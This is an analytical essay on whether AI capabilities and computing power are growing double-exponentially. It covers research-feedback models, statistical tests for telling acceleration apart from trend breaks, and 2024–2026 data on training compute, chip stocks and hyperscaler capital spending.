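While the growth rate is far below its ceiling, the last term is tiny and the growth rate climbs almost exponentially. As the growth rate nears the ceiling, the last term becomes large enough to slow the climb until it levels off. The growth rate therefore follows an S-curve, the early part of which looks like an exponential.

Strictly double-exponential growth requires φ to be exactly 1, and no known law of research keeps it at that value. But an industry's φ could be close to 1, and its growth might then look double-exponential for decades.

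In the formula, a trend break can also produce years of rising growth rates before growth settles at a new rate. If φ is again 0.5 and research growth suddenly jumps from 5% to 20% a year, the growth rate of technology climbs gradually from 10% toward 40%. It reaches 20% after five and a half years and 36% after about sixteen. An observer partway through that climb would find little in the data to show where it would stop.

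### Evidence from computer chips

Moore's law is the obvious place to look for the value of φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares its steady pace with the number of researchers sustaining it. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper also found falling research productivity across the industries, products and firms it studied.

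If λ and φ were both 1, as in Kurzweil's equations, 18 times as many researchers would have made the growth rate 18 times as high, and chip density would have been doubling about every six weeks. It kept doubling roughly every two years, so φ for chips is below 1 unless the additional researchers contributed nothing.

φ isn't far below 1. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Investment therefore doubled about 4.2 times and computing power about 20 times, or 4.8 times for each doubling of investment. (80,000 Hours gives the return as a fivefold increase per doubling, but 4.8 doublings are a 27-fold increase.) In a steady exponential, this ratio equals λ/(1 − φ), so if λ is 1, φ is about 0.8. Investment grew by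 about 7% a year, six times the resource growth rate that Kurzweil's derivation requires.

Whether this means that ideas have become "harder" to find depends on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* responded to an earlier version of the paper, which put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, and called it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The latest doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people than the first.

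The objection is fair, and the research equation can account for it. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries do help, and a chip researcher today adds far more density in absolute terms than one did in 1971. But they don't help enough to keep the percentage gain per researcher constant, which is what matters for whether the growth rate can keep rising.

### When AI does the research

So far R has come from outside. If AI systems carry out the research, R depends on A, because better AI amounts to more researchers or better ones. In the simplest version R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives

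growth rate of A = A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth now accelerates whenever λ + φ is above 1, even if nobody adds money or people. At exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

A technology that starts at one doubling a year completes 10 doublings in the first 14.4 years if λ + φ is 0.9, 14.4 doublings if the sum is 1, and infinitely many if it is 1.1. Lifland and Jurkovic's curve for AI's time horizon, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, corresponds to a sum of about 1.15.

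None of these outcomes is a double exponential, which would require the growth rate to rise in proportion to the logarithm of A. In the research equation, the growth rate either rises with a power of A or doesn't rise at all. People who expect a feedback loop in AI research to produce double-exponential growth must therefore assume either that the loop weakens at just the right pace as it runs, or that an outside input keeps growing while φ stays close to 1.

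The condition λ + φ > 1 is much easier to meet than Kurzweil's φ = 1. Chips, with λ at 1 and φ at 0.8, fall short of his condition but have a sum of 1.8. Chip progress would therefore explode, despite strongly diminishing returns, if chips designed their successors without help and research effort rose in step with computing power. But chip research also needs engineers, laboratories and factories, which don't multiply when processors get faster.

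When φ is below 1, the condition is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. For AI software, 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, each doubling lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who then produce the next doubling.

The assumption that research effort keeps pace with technology is optimistic. If a 1% improvement in A raises research effort by only β%, the condition for a rising growth rate becomes λβ + φ > 1. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, a 1% improvement in A has to raise research effort by more than 0.5%.

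Cunningham and colleagues divide that pass-through into steps. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems contribute more to research. The strength of the loop is the product of the responses at each step, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. Their rough calibration suggests that the loop in AI research is getting stronger but is still below the threshold.

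They also add the link Sandberg found missing. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn make AI more capable. This loop can exist within a single company long before it shows in national output. Its strength adds to that of the research loop, so the two together may sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone.

Old estimates of φ may not carry over to AI researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. One is that people must learn ever more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that can absorb much more of what is known may escape that burden, and φ would then be higher for AI than for people. The other is that researchers find the easy ideas first. They write that AI might be better at finding ideas, but it doesn't change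 which ideas there are to find.

### Speed and staying power

A loop can cross the threshold and still run slowly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium, and a reactor above its threshold grows exponentially, not hyperbolically. But delay matters in research loops too. New software can be in use within days, while a new chip factory takes years to build, so 80,000 Hours expects a loop through algorithms to play out over months and loops through chips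 and robots over five to 20 years.

The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. Sandberg describes a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in which money buys artificial members of the computer science community, and the larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper. The model starts when machines approach human ability, with the price of computing halving every four years. If spending at first buys the equivalent of the whole existing community each year, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that money, it takes about 21 years.

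A loop can also cross the threshold and then fall back. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and expect AI to produce some, because it will help with certain parts of AI development more than others. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of a thousand. The total falls by only about half, and further improvement to the same process achieves almost nothing. Some methods also have little room left to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. The growth rate rises during a spurt, but it stops rising once the unimproved process accounts for most of the computing power used, unless AI begins to speed up that process too.

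### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues sort accelerating growth into two types. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. They place Kurzweil's forecast in Type I and Vinge's in Type II. Type I includes double-exponential growth, but also slower acceleration, such as a growth rate that rises by one percentage point a year forever.

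Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task in producing goods, while ideas continue to improve at a steady rate g. Output is then technology times capital, and if people invest a share s of it, ignoring wear and tear,

growth rate of output = g + sA

The second term grows exponentially because A does. Like Kurzweil's first derivation, this depends on something growing exponentially at a steady rate without feedback, in this case the flow of ideas. That growth need not be fast. If g is 2% and sA starts at 3%, output grows by 5% a year at first, 8% after 35 years and 14% after 70.

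If machines also take over research, the explosion becomes Type II, because the better ideas they produce lead to more machines. The paper's equations set λ to 1, so any φ above zero meets the earlier condition, λ + φ > 1.

Partial automation can be enough for a Type II explosion. If plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work fairly easily, automating half the tasks in production and half in research produces one when φ is 0.5. But if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, output depends on the tasks that improve least, and growth stays finite as long as some of those need people. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, expects such "weak links" to slow any acceleration that AI brings.

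Even then, automation can raise the growth rate. Suppose that AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining research tasks every year and never finishes. A fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effective research effort per task grows exponentially. Aghion and colleagues show that the growth rate of technology then settles at

(g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_C is the addition from automation. A single wave of automation, by contrast, lifts the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged if φ is below 1.

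Continuous but incomplete automation therefore leads to faster but steady exponential growth. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek list this outcome separately from both types of explosion and compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. AI could do a growing share of research for decades and speed it up considerably without making the growth rate rise forever.

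## How could one tell a double exponential from a single step up?

The doubling time keeps falling in a double exponential but falls only once in a single step up, so measuring it over several successive periods would distinguish the two. Over a few years, though, the two patterns differ by less than the error in most measurements of technology, so telling them apart requires either a long data series or a very strong acceleration.

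### What each kind of growth predicts

Every quantity in the table starts with a doubling time of about 12 months. Each later column gives the quantity's doubling time, in months, at that year's growth rate.

| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | stay constant | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Trend break in year 3 | drop once, then stay constant | 12 | 12 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
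| Double exponential | shrink by the same proportion each year (here 13%) | 12 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Hyperbolic | shrink by the same amount each year, to zero at a fixed date (here year 10) | 12 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Saturation (here at 256 times the starting level) | lengthen, slowly at first | 12 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 15.0 | 24.0 |

In year 4 the trend break and the double exponential have the same doubling time, and the hyperbola's is close to theirs. Saturation is just as easy to miss early on, because its doubling time has barely changed by then.

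Real growth can also fall between these types. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A double exponential would grow faster, by 10%, 20% and then 40%.

A single technology could pass through several rows of the table. Ord thinks each round of the feedback loop, in which AI helps produce a better AI, will get shorter as machines take over the work, but only down to a minimum, because some steps can't be hurried. If each round improves AI by a constant proportion, growth is steady at first, then accelerates, then settles into a faster steady exponential, and finally plateaus. He also shows that a loop strong enough to produce a hyperbola when feedback is instant can produce a double exponential when every round takes a fixed time. The research equation assumes instant feedback,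 so it leaves out this route.

Doubling times are a safer test than "acceleration" in the everyday sense. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, defines superexponential growth by a positive third derivative, meaning that acceleration is itself increasing. An ordinary exponential meets that definition, and so does t³, whose doubling time keeps lengthening. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times.

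### How long the series must be

Suppose a quantity is doubling once a year midway through the observed period, and its growth rate doubles every five years. The table shows how far this double exponential lies above the best-fitting straight line on a logarithmic chart at the two ends of the period. The last column gives the number of evenly spaced measurements, each typically off by a factor of two, needed for the bend to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

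| Length of series | Distance from the straight line at the ends | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7–8% | about 1,850 |
| 5 years | 21–24% | about 240 |
| 7 years | 44–55% | about 60 |
| 10 years | a factor of 2.1–2.6 | about 15 |

The required number of measurements falls with the fourth power of the series' length, so a series twice as long needs a sixteenth as many. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If errors in neighbouring measurements tend to go in the same direction, as Nagy and colleagues assumed for computing, the test needs more measurements.

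Time horizon estimates for the strongest AI models can realistically be off by a factor of two. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If this is a 95% interval, the typical error is nearly a factor of two. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact.

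A double exponential can be detected sooner if the quantity grows faster or its growth rate rises faster. If the quantity doubles every four months instead of every year, the three-year departure rises from 7–8% to about 24%. If it doubles yearly but its growth rate also doubles every year, the departure is roughly 40 to 60%. A strong feedback loop in AI research could therefore become visible within a few years, whereas the slow acceleration in Kurzweil's formula takes decades to detect.

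It takes about twice as long to rule out a trend break as a steady exponential, because two straight lines can follow a curve much more closely than one can. Over ten years, the best pair of lines stays within about 25% of the double exponential in the first example, roughly as close as a single line does over five years.

Climate scientists face the same problem with more data. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) tested monthly temperatures from 1970 to 2025 for a rising rate of warming. With one of his curves, the acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one dataset, late 2023 in another and mid-2024 in a third. Two other datasets didn't yet show it after he corrected for repeated testing. He could learn little about the shape of the acceleration even from 56 years of data, because two of his curves were almost interchangeable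 over that period.

### How to find a break that isn't there

The most common mistake is to pick the date where a chart seems to bend, then test that date as if it had been chosen before seeing the data. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured how much this distorts the results. Economists suspected that the trend of US output had changed at some point after the Second World War. The usual test computes an F statistic, which is higher the better a broken line fits compared with an unbroken one. Under standard tables, any value above 3.1 was significant at the 5% level.

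Christiano generated 1,000 artificial series that resembled US output but had no break. The correct threshold for the F statistic was 5.5 for a date in the middle of the series chosen without looking at the data, but 10.2 if a researcher picked the date with the highest F statistic. The highest value in the real data was 6.14, and the same search would find a higher one in more than 40% of the artificial series. With the conventional threshold, a researcher could find a "break" in almost all of them.

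Even with the correct threshold, a break test can't distinguish a step from a smooth curve. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, the test will find and date a break even in a trend that bends smoothly. A significant break in a series on AI therefore shows that growth wasn't steady, but a double exponential could produce the same result.

Estimated break dates near either end of the data need care. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* (2018) reports that the standard method places the break in US growth in the 1970s, in 1952 or around 2000, depending on which years the sample includes. For this reason, *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) excludes the first and last tenth of its series from the search. Recent AI breaks tend to fall near the end of the data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's finding that Anthropic's test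 scores began rising faster around October 2025, which left only about a year of data after the break.

A change in how progress is measured can also change the shape of the trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a common cycle in which models master a test soon after it appears and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. METR's horizon avoids this by rating every task by the time a person needs to do it. But in the discussion below *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR said that people had timed only about five of the 30 longest tasks and that the other times were estimates. He recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimates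 for long tasks are too high, the horizon will seem to accelerate when models reach those tasks.

The trend also depends on which models are included. Keeping only record-setters, as Nagy and colleagues did, favours lucky measurements. The highest score among ten equally capable models will on average be 1.5 standard errors above their true level, and among a hundred it will be 2.5 above. The record can therefore rise as the number of models grows, even if their ability doesn't change. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, which Epoch AI guards against by filling in daily values between records.

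Leaving models out can also hide an acceleration. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a one-off jump with no change of pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out.

### Testing a curve on data it has not seen

A curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the time horizon, including a steady exponential, an accelerating quadratic and one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. On average, the steady exponential reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 and the quadratic in December 2029, while the curve that levels off almost never reached it. The paper also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they gave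 almost no information about when such a singularity would come.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) found that an S-curve fitted METR's data better than exponential growth, and forecast a plateau in the near future. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was twice its estimate for the previous leader from two months earlier. The interval around the new estimate is too wide for that result alone to refute the S-curve, but the result doesn't look like the start of a plateau.

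Cross-validation tests how well each curve forecasts. The analyst hides the later part of the series, fits each curve to the earlier part, and measures how far its predictions miss the hidden data. The analyst then moves one observation from the hidden part to the visible part and repeats the test. A curve that fits random variation in the early data will usually do worse on later data.

Epoch AI tested eight curves with this procedure, including a double exponential for the time horizon. It required at least four or five observations before the first forecast and ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It then dropped observations to see whether the ranking changed, and counted a curve among the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials.

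Six months is a short horizon for distinguishing a single step up from a double exponential. In the first table, the trend break and the double exponential are growing at the same pace in year 4. If both start from the same level that year, their forecasts differ by only 2% after six months and 45% after two years, but by a factor of five after four years. A short test can show which curve matches the current growth rate, but it provides little evidence about whether that rate will keep rising. Epoch AI chose six months as a compromise because its series were too short for long forecasts.

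### The unit decides what "exponential" means

The Elo ratings of chess programs rise by a similar number of points each year, so people often say the programs improve linearly. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 points multiply those odds by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. If the rating itself started to grow exponentially, the odds would grow double-exponentially.

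Both descriptions are valid, but neither can be used to measure progress until someone specifies the unit. The same applies to the ECI and any other score whose points have no meaning outside the test. A steeper line on such an index shows acceleration only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Claims about double-exponential growth should therefore use units such as dollars, operations per second or hours of work.

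Even in a natural unit, steady progress can look like accelerating growth. Suppose an AI system's failure rate falls by one percentage point a year, from 4% to zero. The average number of tasks per failure then rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100 before becoming infinite, which is hyperbolic growth. Ord uses a similar example and notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses, which is much less than unlimited intelligence.

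Ord finds that if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. But a quantity can grow superexponentially while its logarithm rises quite slowly, so the choice of unit matters more for Kurzweil's double exponential than for a hyperbola.

### What strong evidence would look like

Strong evidence for a double exponential would start with a doubling time that shortens several times in a row on the same measure. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These figures fit that pattern, but the last one covers fewer than two doublings. If growth were steady and each estimate came from separate data, three estimates would fall in decreasing order by chance one time in six, and four would one time in 24.

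A trend break makes it more likely that estimates of the doubling time will fall in order by chance, because the break causes one real drop. With a large break halfway through, four estimates would fall in order one time in four. Six estimates, three on each side of the break, would do so one time in 36. Under a double exponential, the doubling time should also shorten by a similar proportion from each estimate to the next.

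Agreement between indicators is stronger evidence when they don't share weaknesses. The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can train models intensively. These measures could all accelerate even if AI progress on other work did not. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such measures with OpenAI's data on real research tasks. In that data, the length of task OpenAI's AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

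The rising rate must also not come from rising spending alone, since such an acceleration ends when budgets stop growing faster. Anthropic's safety policy contains a similar test. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

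According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR put the pace at 1.9 times its earlier rate and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. But a one-time trend break would also produce a single doubling of the pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the finding that AI research is going faster from the question of whether the feedback loop would keep accelerating with compute held fixed. He took the report as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for such a loop. Outsiders can't settle the question from the public version of the report because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

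A successful forecast would be the hardest evidence to explain away. Forecasters would have to publish the measure, the rule for choosing models and the expected doubling times before the data arrive. They would also have to forecast far enough ahead for the two curves to differ measurably. That takes about four years for the curves in the first table if measurements are off by a factor of two. For AI measures that double every few months, one or two years could be enough if the acceleration is strong.

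## Is the supply of computing power growing at a rising rate?

The computing power available for AI is growing several-fold a year, but most measures of it have grown at a steady or falling rate since 2024. The main exception is capital spending, which is growing somewhat faster in 2026 than in 2025, though forecasters expect its growth to slow in 2027.

What AI can do could still grow double-exponentially if φ is 1, even if the supply of computing power grows at a steady rate. A steady rate would only mean that hardware itself has not shifted to double-exponential growth.

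### Factors that multiply

The number of operations that go into training a model is a product of four factors:

C = M · P · T · U

Training compute, C, equals M × P × T × U, where M is the money spent on chips, P is the operations per second that each dollar buys, T is the length of the training run in seconds, and U is the share of the chips' capacity that the run uses. Because C is a product, the logarithmic growth rates of its factors add up. If spending doubles each year, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.5, runs get 1.2 times longer and utilization stays constant, training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 every year. That is faster than any of the factors, but it is still exponential growth. For C to grow double-exponentially, the growth rate of at least one factor has to keep rising.

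Training time (T) and the share of available chips used in a run (U) are unlikely to keep the growth rate rising. A developer won't wait indefinitely for a model to finish training, and no run can use more than all of the chips. Increases in either one speed up growth only for a while.

The remaining factors are spending and price-performance, and spending contributes more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the estimates cover different periods, but it suggests that spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

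### Training runs

Training compute for the largest language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, compared with every 5.6 months in a longer series that starts in 2010. The difference isn't evidence of acceleration, because the two series cover different sets of models and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the newer one, four- to sixfold growth a year, includes the older estimate of 4.4-fold.

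The series also provides little information about 2026. The largest training run on record is still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the fivefold trend, a run roughly eight times as large would be expected by November 2026. One may well have happened, but the leading companies don't publish these figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025.

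For Anthropic there is one indirect clue, METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's recent speedup.

### The largest machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracked the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware costs rose 1.9-fold and power needs doubled. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts.

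Growth since then looks faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. However, it fitted that trend to only ten record-holders, and when it varied the data within their likely errors, the estimates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1, which includes the earlier rate of 2.5. A data centre also differs from a supercomputer, since its owner may not use all of its chips for one job. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, which is slightly above the earlier doubling.

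Data centres under construction indicate how much computing power will be added soon, because one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Going from 1.5 million in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028 would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI reviewed every known project that could become the largest and concluded that the computing capacity of the largest site is unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028.

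A developer could still get around the limits of one site by linking several. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that companies will do this more as electricity becomes scarce. The record for computing power at a single site would then understate how much they can use for training.

### The stock of chips

Growth in AI chip sales clearly slowed and then held steady. The computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales by July 2026.

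Some suppliers are growing much faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, though this is only one product in one quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

The stock of installed chips can grow faster than annual sales for a while, but if sales grow at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, which implies sales of around 13 million that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add another 33 million, and the stock will grow 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock will grow 2.6-fold in 2027, and its growth will get closer to 2.5-fold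 each year after that.

Published estimates don't show the growth rate rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in a January 2026 headline that global computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. By November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold over the latest year.

Constant annual growth rates have also predicted the stock of computing power well so far. *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, assumed that each year chips would improve 1.35-fold and production would grow 1.65-fold. It projected that the stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents at the time to 100 million by the end of 2027. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 18 million by the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million.

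A chip's usefulness depends on more than how many operations it performs per second. Epoch AI has also begun to count memory and communication between chips, which matter for running AI agents, systems that work through long tasks step by step. By this measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. Useful computing power may therefore be growing much faster than the usual count of operations per second, but one year's figure can't show whether its growth rate is rising.

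### Capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this hardware. Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results that they had spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%. The companies later raised those plans, then trimmed them slightly. At the end of October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their planned 2026 total at $720–740 billion. The four had just spent over $210 billion in one quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

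The growth rate of spending appears to have risen. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending grew by roughly 64% in 2025 and is on course to grow by 76–80% in 2026. Epoch AI puts the 2025 growth at 70%, which would make the acceleration smaller, and in May it described the growth as "relatively steady".

Even the larger increase is only one step up. For a double exponential, the continuously compounded rate would have to rise by a similar proportion again, and spending would have to grow by about 96% in 2027, to $1.4 trillion for the four companies. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. Other forecasters, who count more companies, also expect growth to slow:

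| Forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies (their plans for 2026, Fitzgerald's expectation for 2027) | 76–80% | about 37% | – |
| Nine cloud companies (TrendForce) | 106% | 60% | – |
| All AI capital spending (UBS) | – | 40% | 7% |

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts hyperscaler capital spending of $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Its totals include Oracle and four Chinese companies. The bank UBS expects AI spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

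These forecasts deserve some scepticism, because forecasters have been raising them. In January the four companies' plans for 2026 totalled only about $640 billion. SpaceX, a large newcomer that now owns xAI, is also increasing its investment much faster than the rest. It expects to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

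Growth in total spending can also speed up because the mix of spending changes. If a company spends $100 billion on AI and $100 billion on everything else, and its AI spending doubles every year while the rest stays flat, its total spending grows by 50% in the first year, 67% in the second and 80% in the third, although neither part's growth rate has risen. The effect fades once AI makes up most of the total. TrendForce expects AI servers to make up about 81% of the value of all servers in 2027, so this effect may be fading.

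Some of the extra money buys no extra computing power. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. According to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), the main reasons were higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers demanding payment in advance. In the formula above, higher prices raise M but lower P, so C stays the same. Paying in advance moves spending earlier without adding chips.

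### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long unless the economy speeds up too. If the four companies' spending grew by 77% a year from $725 billion in 2026, it would reach $22 trillion in 2032 and $39 trillion in 2033. US output was about $30 trillion a year in late 2025, according to RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows*. Spending would pass that level after about six and a half years, or less than a year later than that if US output grew by 5% a year in dollar terms.

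Spending reaches the limit sooner if its growth rate rises. If the growth rate started at the same level but doubled every five years, spending would pass $30 trillion after about 4.6 years. M can therefore grow double-exponentially only for a short time, unless output starts to grow at a comparable rate. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

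The practical limit on spending is much lower than total national output. At 77% growth a year, the four companies would be spending a tenth of present US output in about two and a half years. They are already running short of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (the money left after running costs and investment) fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that the companies are borrowing on an unprecedented scale and selling shares, and that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day after its results. Higher revenue from AI could pay for further growth, but until it does, spending depends on how long lenders and shareholders are willing to support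 it.

Individual developers can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their growth would have to fall to the industry's rate.

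To keep quadrupling beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. OpenAI's plans already point to slower growth. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year.

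### Power, parts and building time

Construction time also limits how quickly spending can add computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. Chip factories take years as well, and a data centre needs components from many suppliers at once. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because, Fitzgerald reports, other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered.

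Customers respond by ordering further ahead. At the end of September Alphabet had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years. Commitments of that size make it likely that the build-out will continue, but they don't make factories open sooner.

When supply responds slowly, faster growth in demand raises prices before it raises capacity. That seems to be happening, since Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. High prices give suppliers a reason to expand, so they could precede faster growth in capacity. They could just as well mean that suppliers are already building as fast as they can. The figures for late 2026 are consistent with both explanations.

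Electricity is the hardest input to multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends it reports continue, the leading machine in June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw nine gigawatts. That is as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses.

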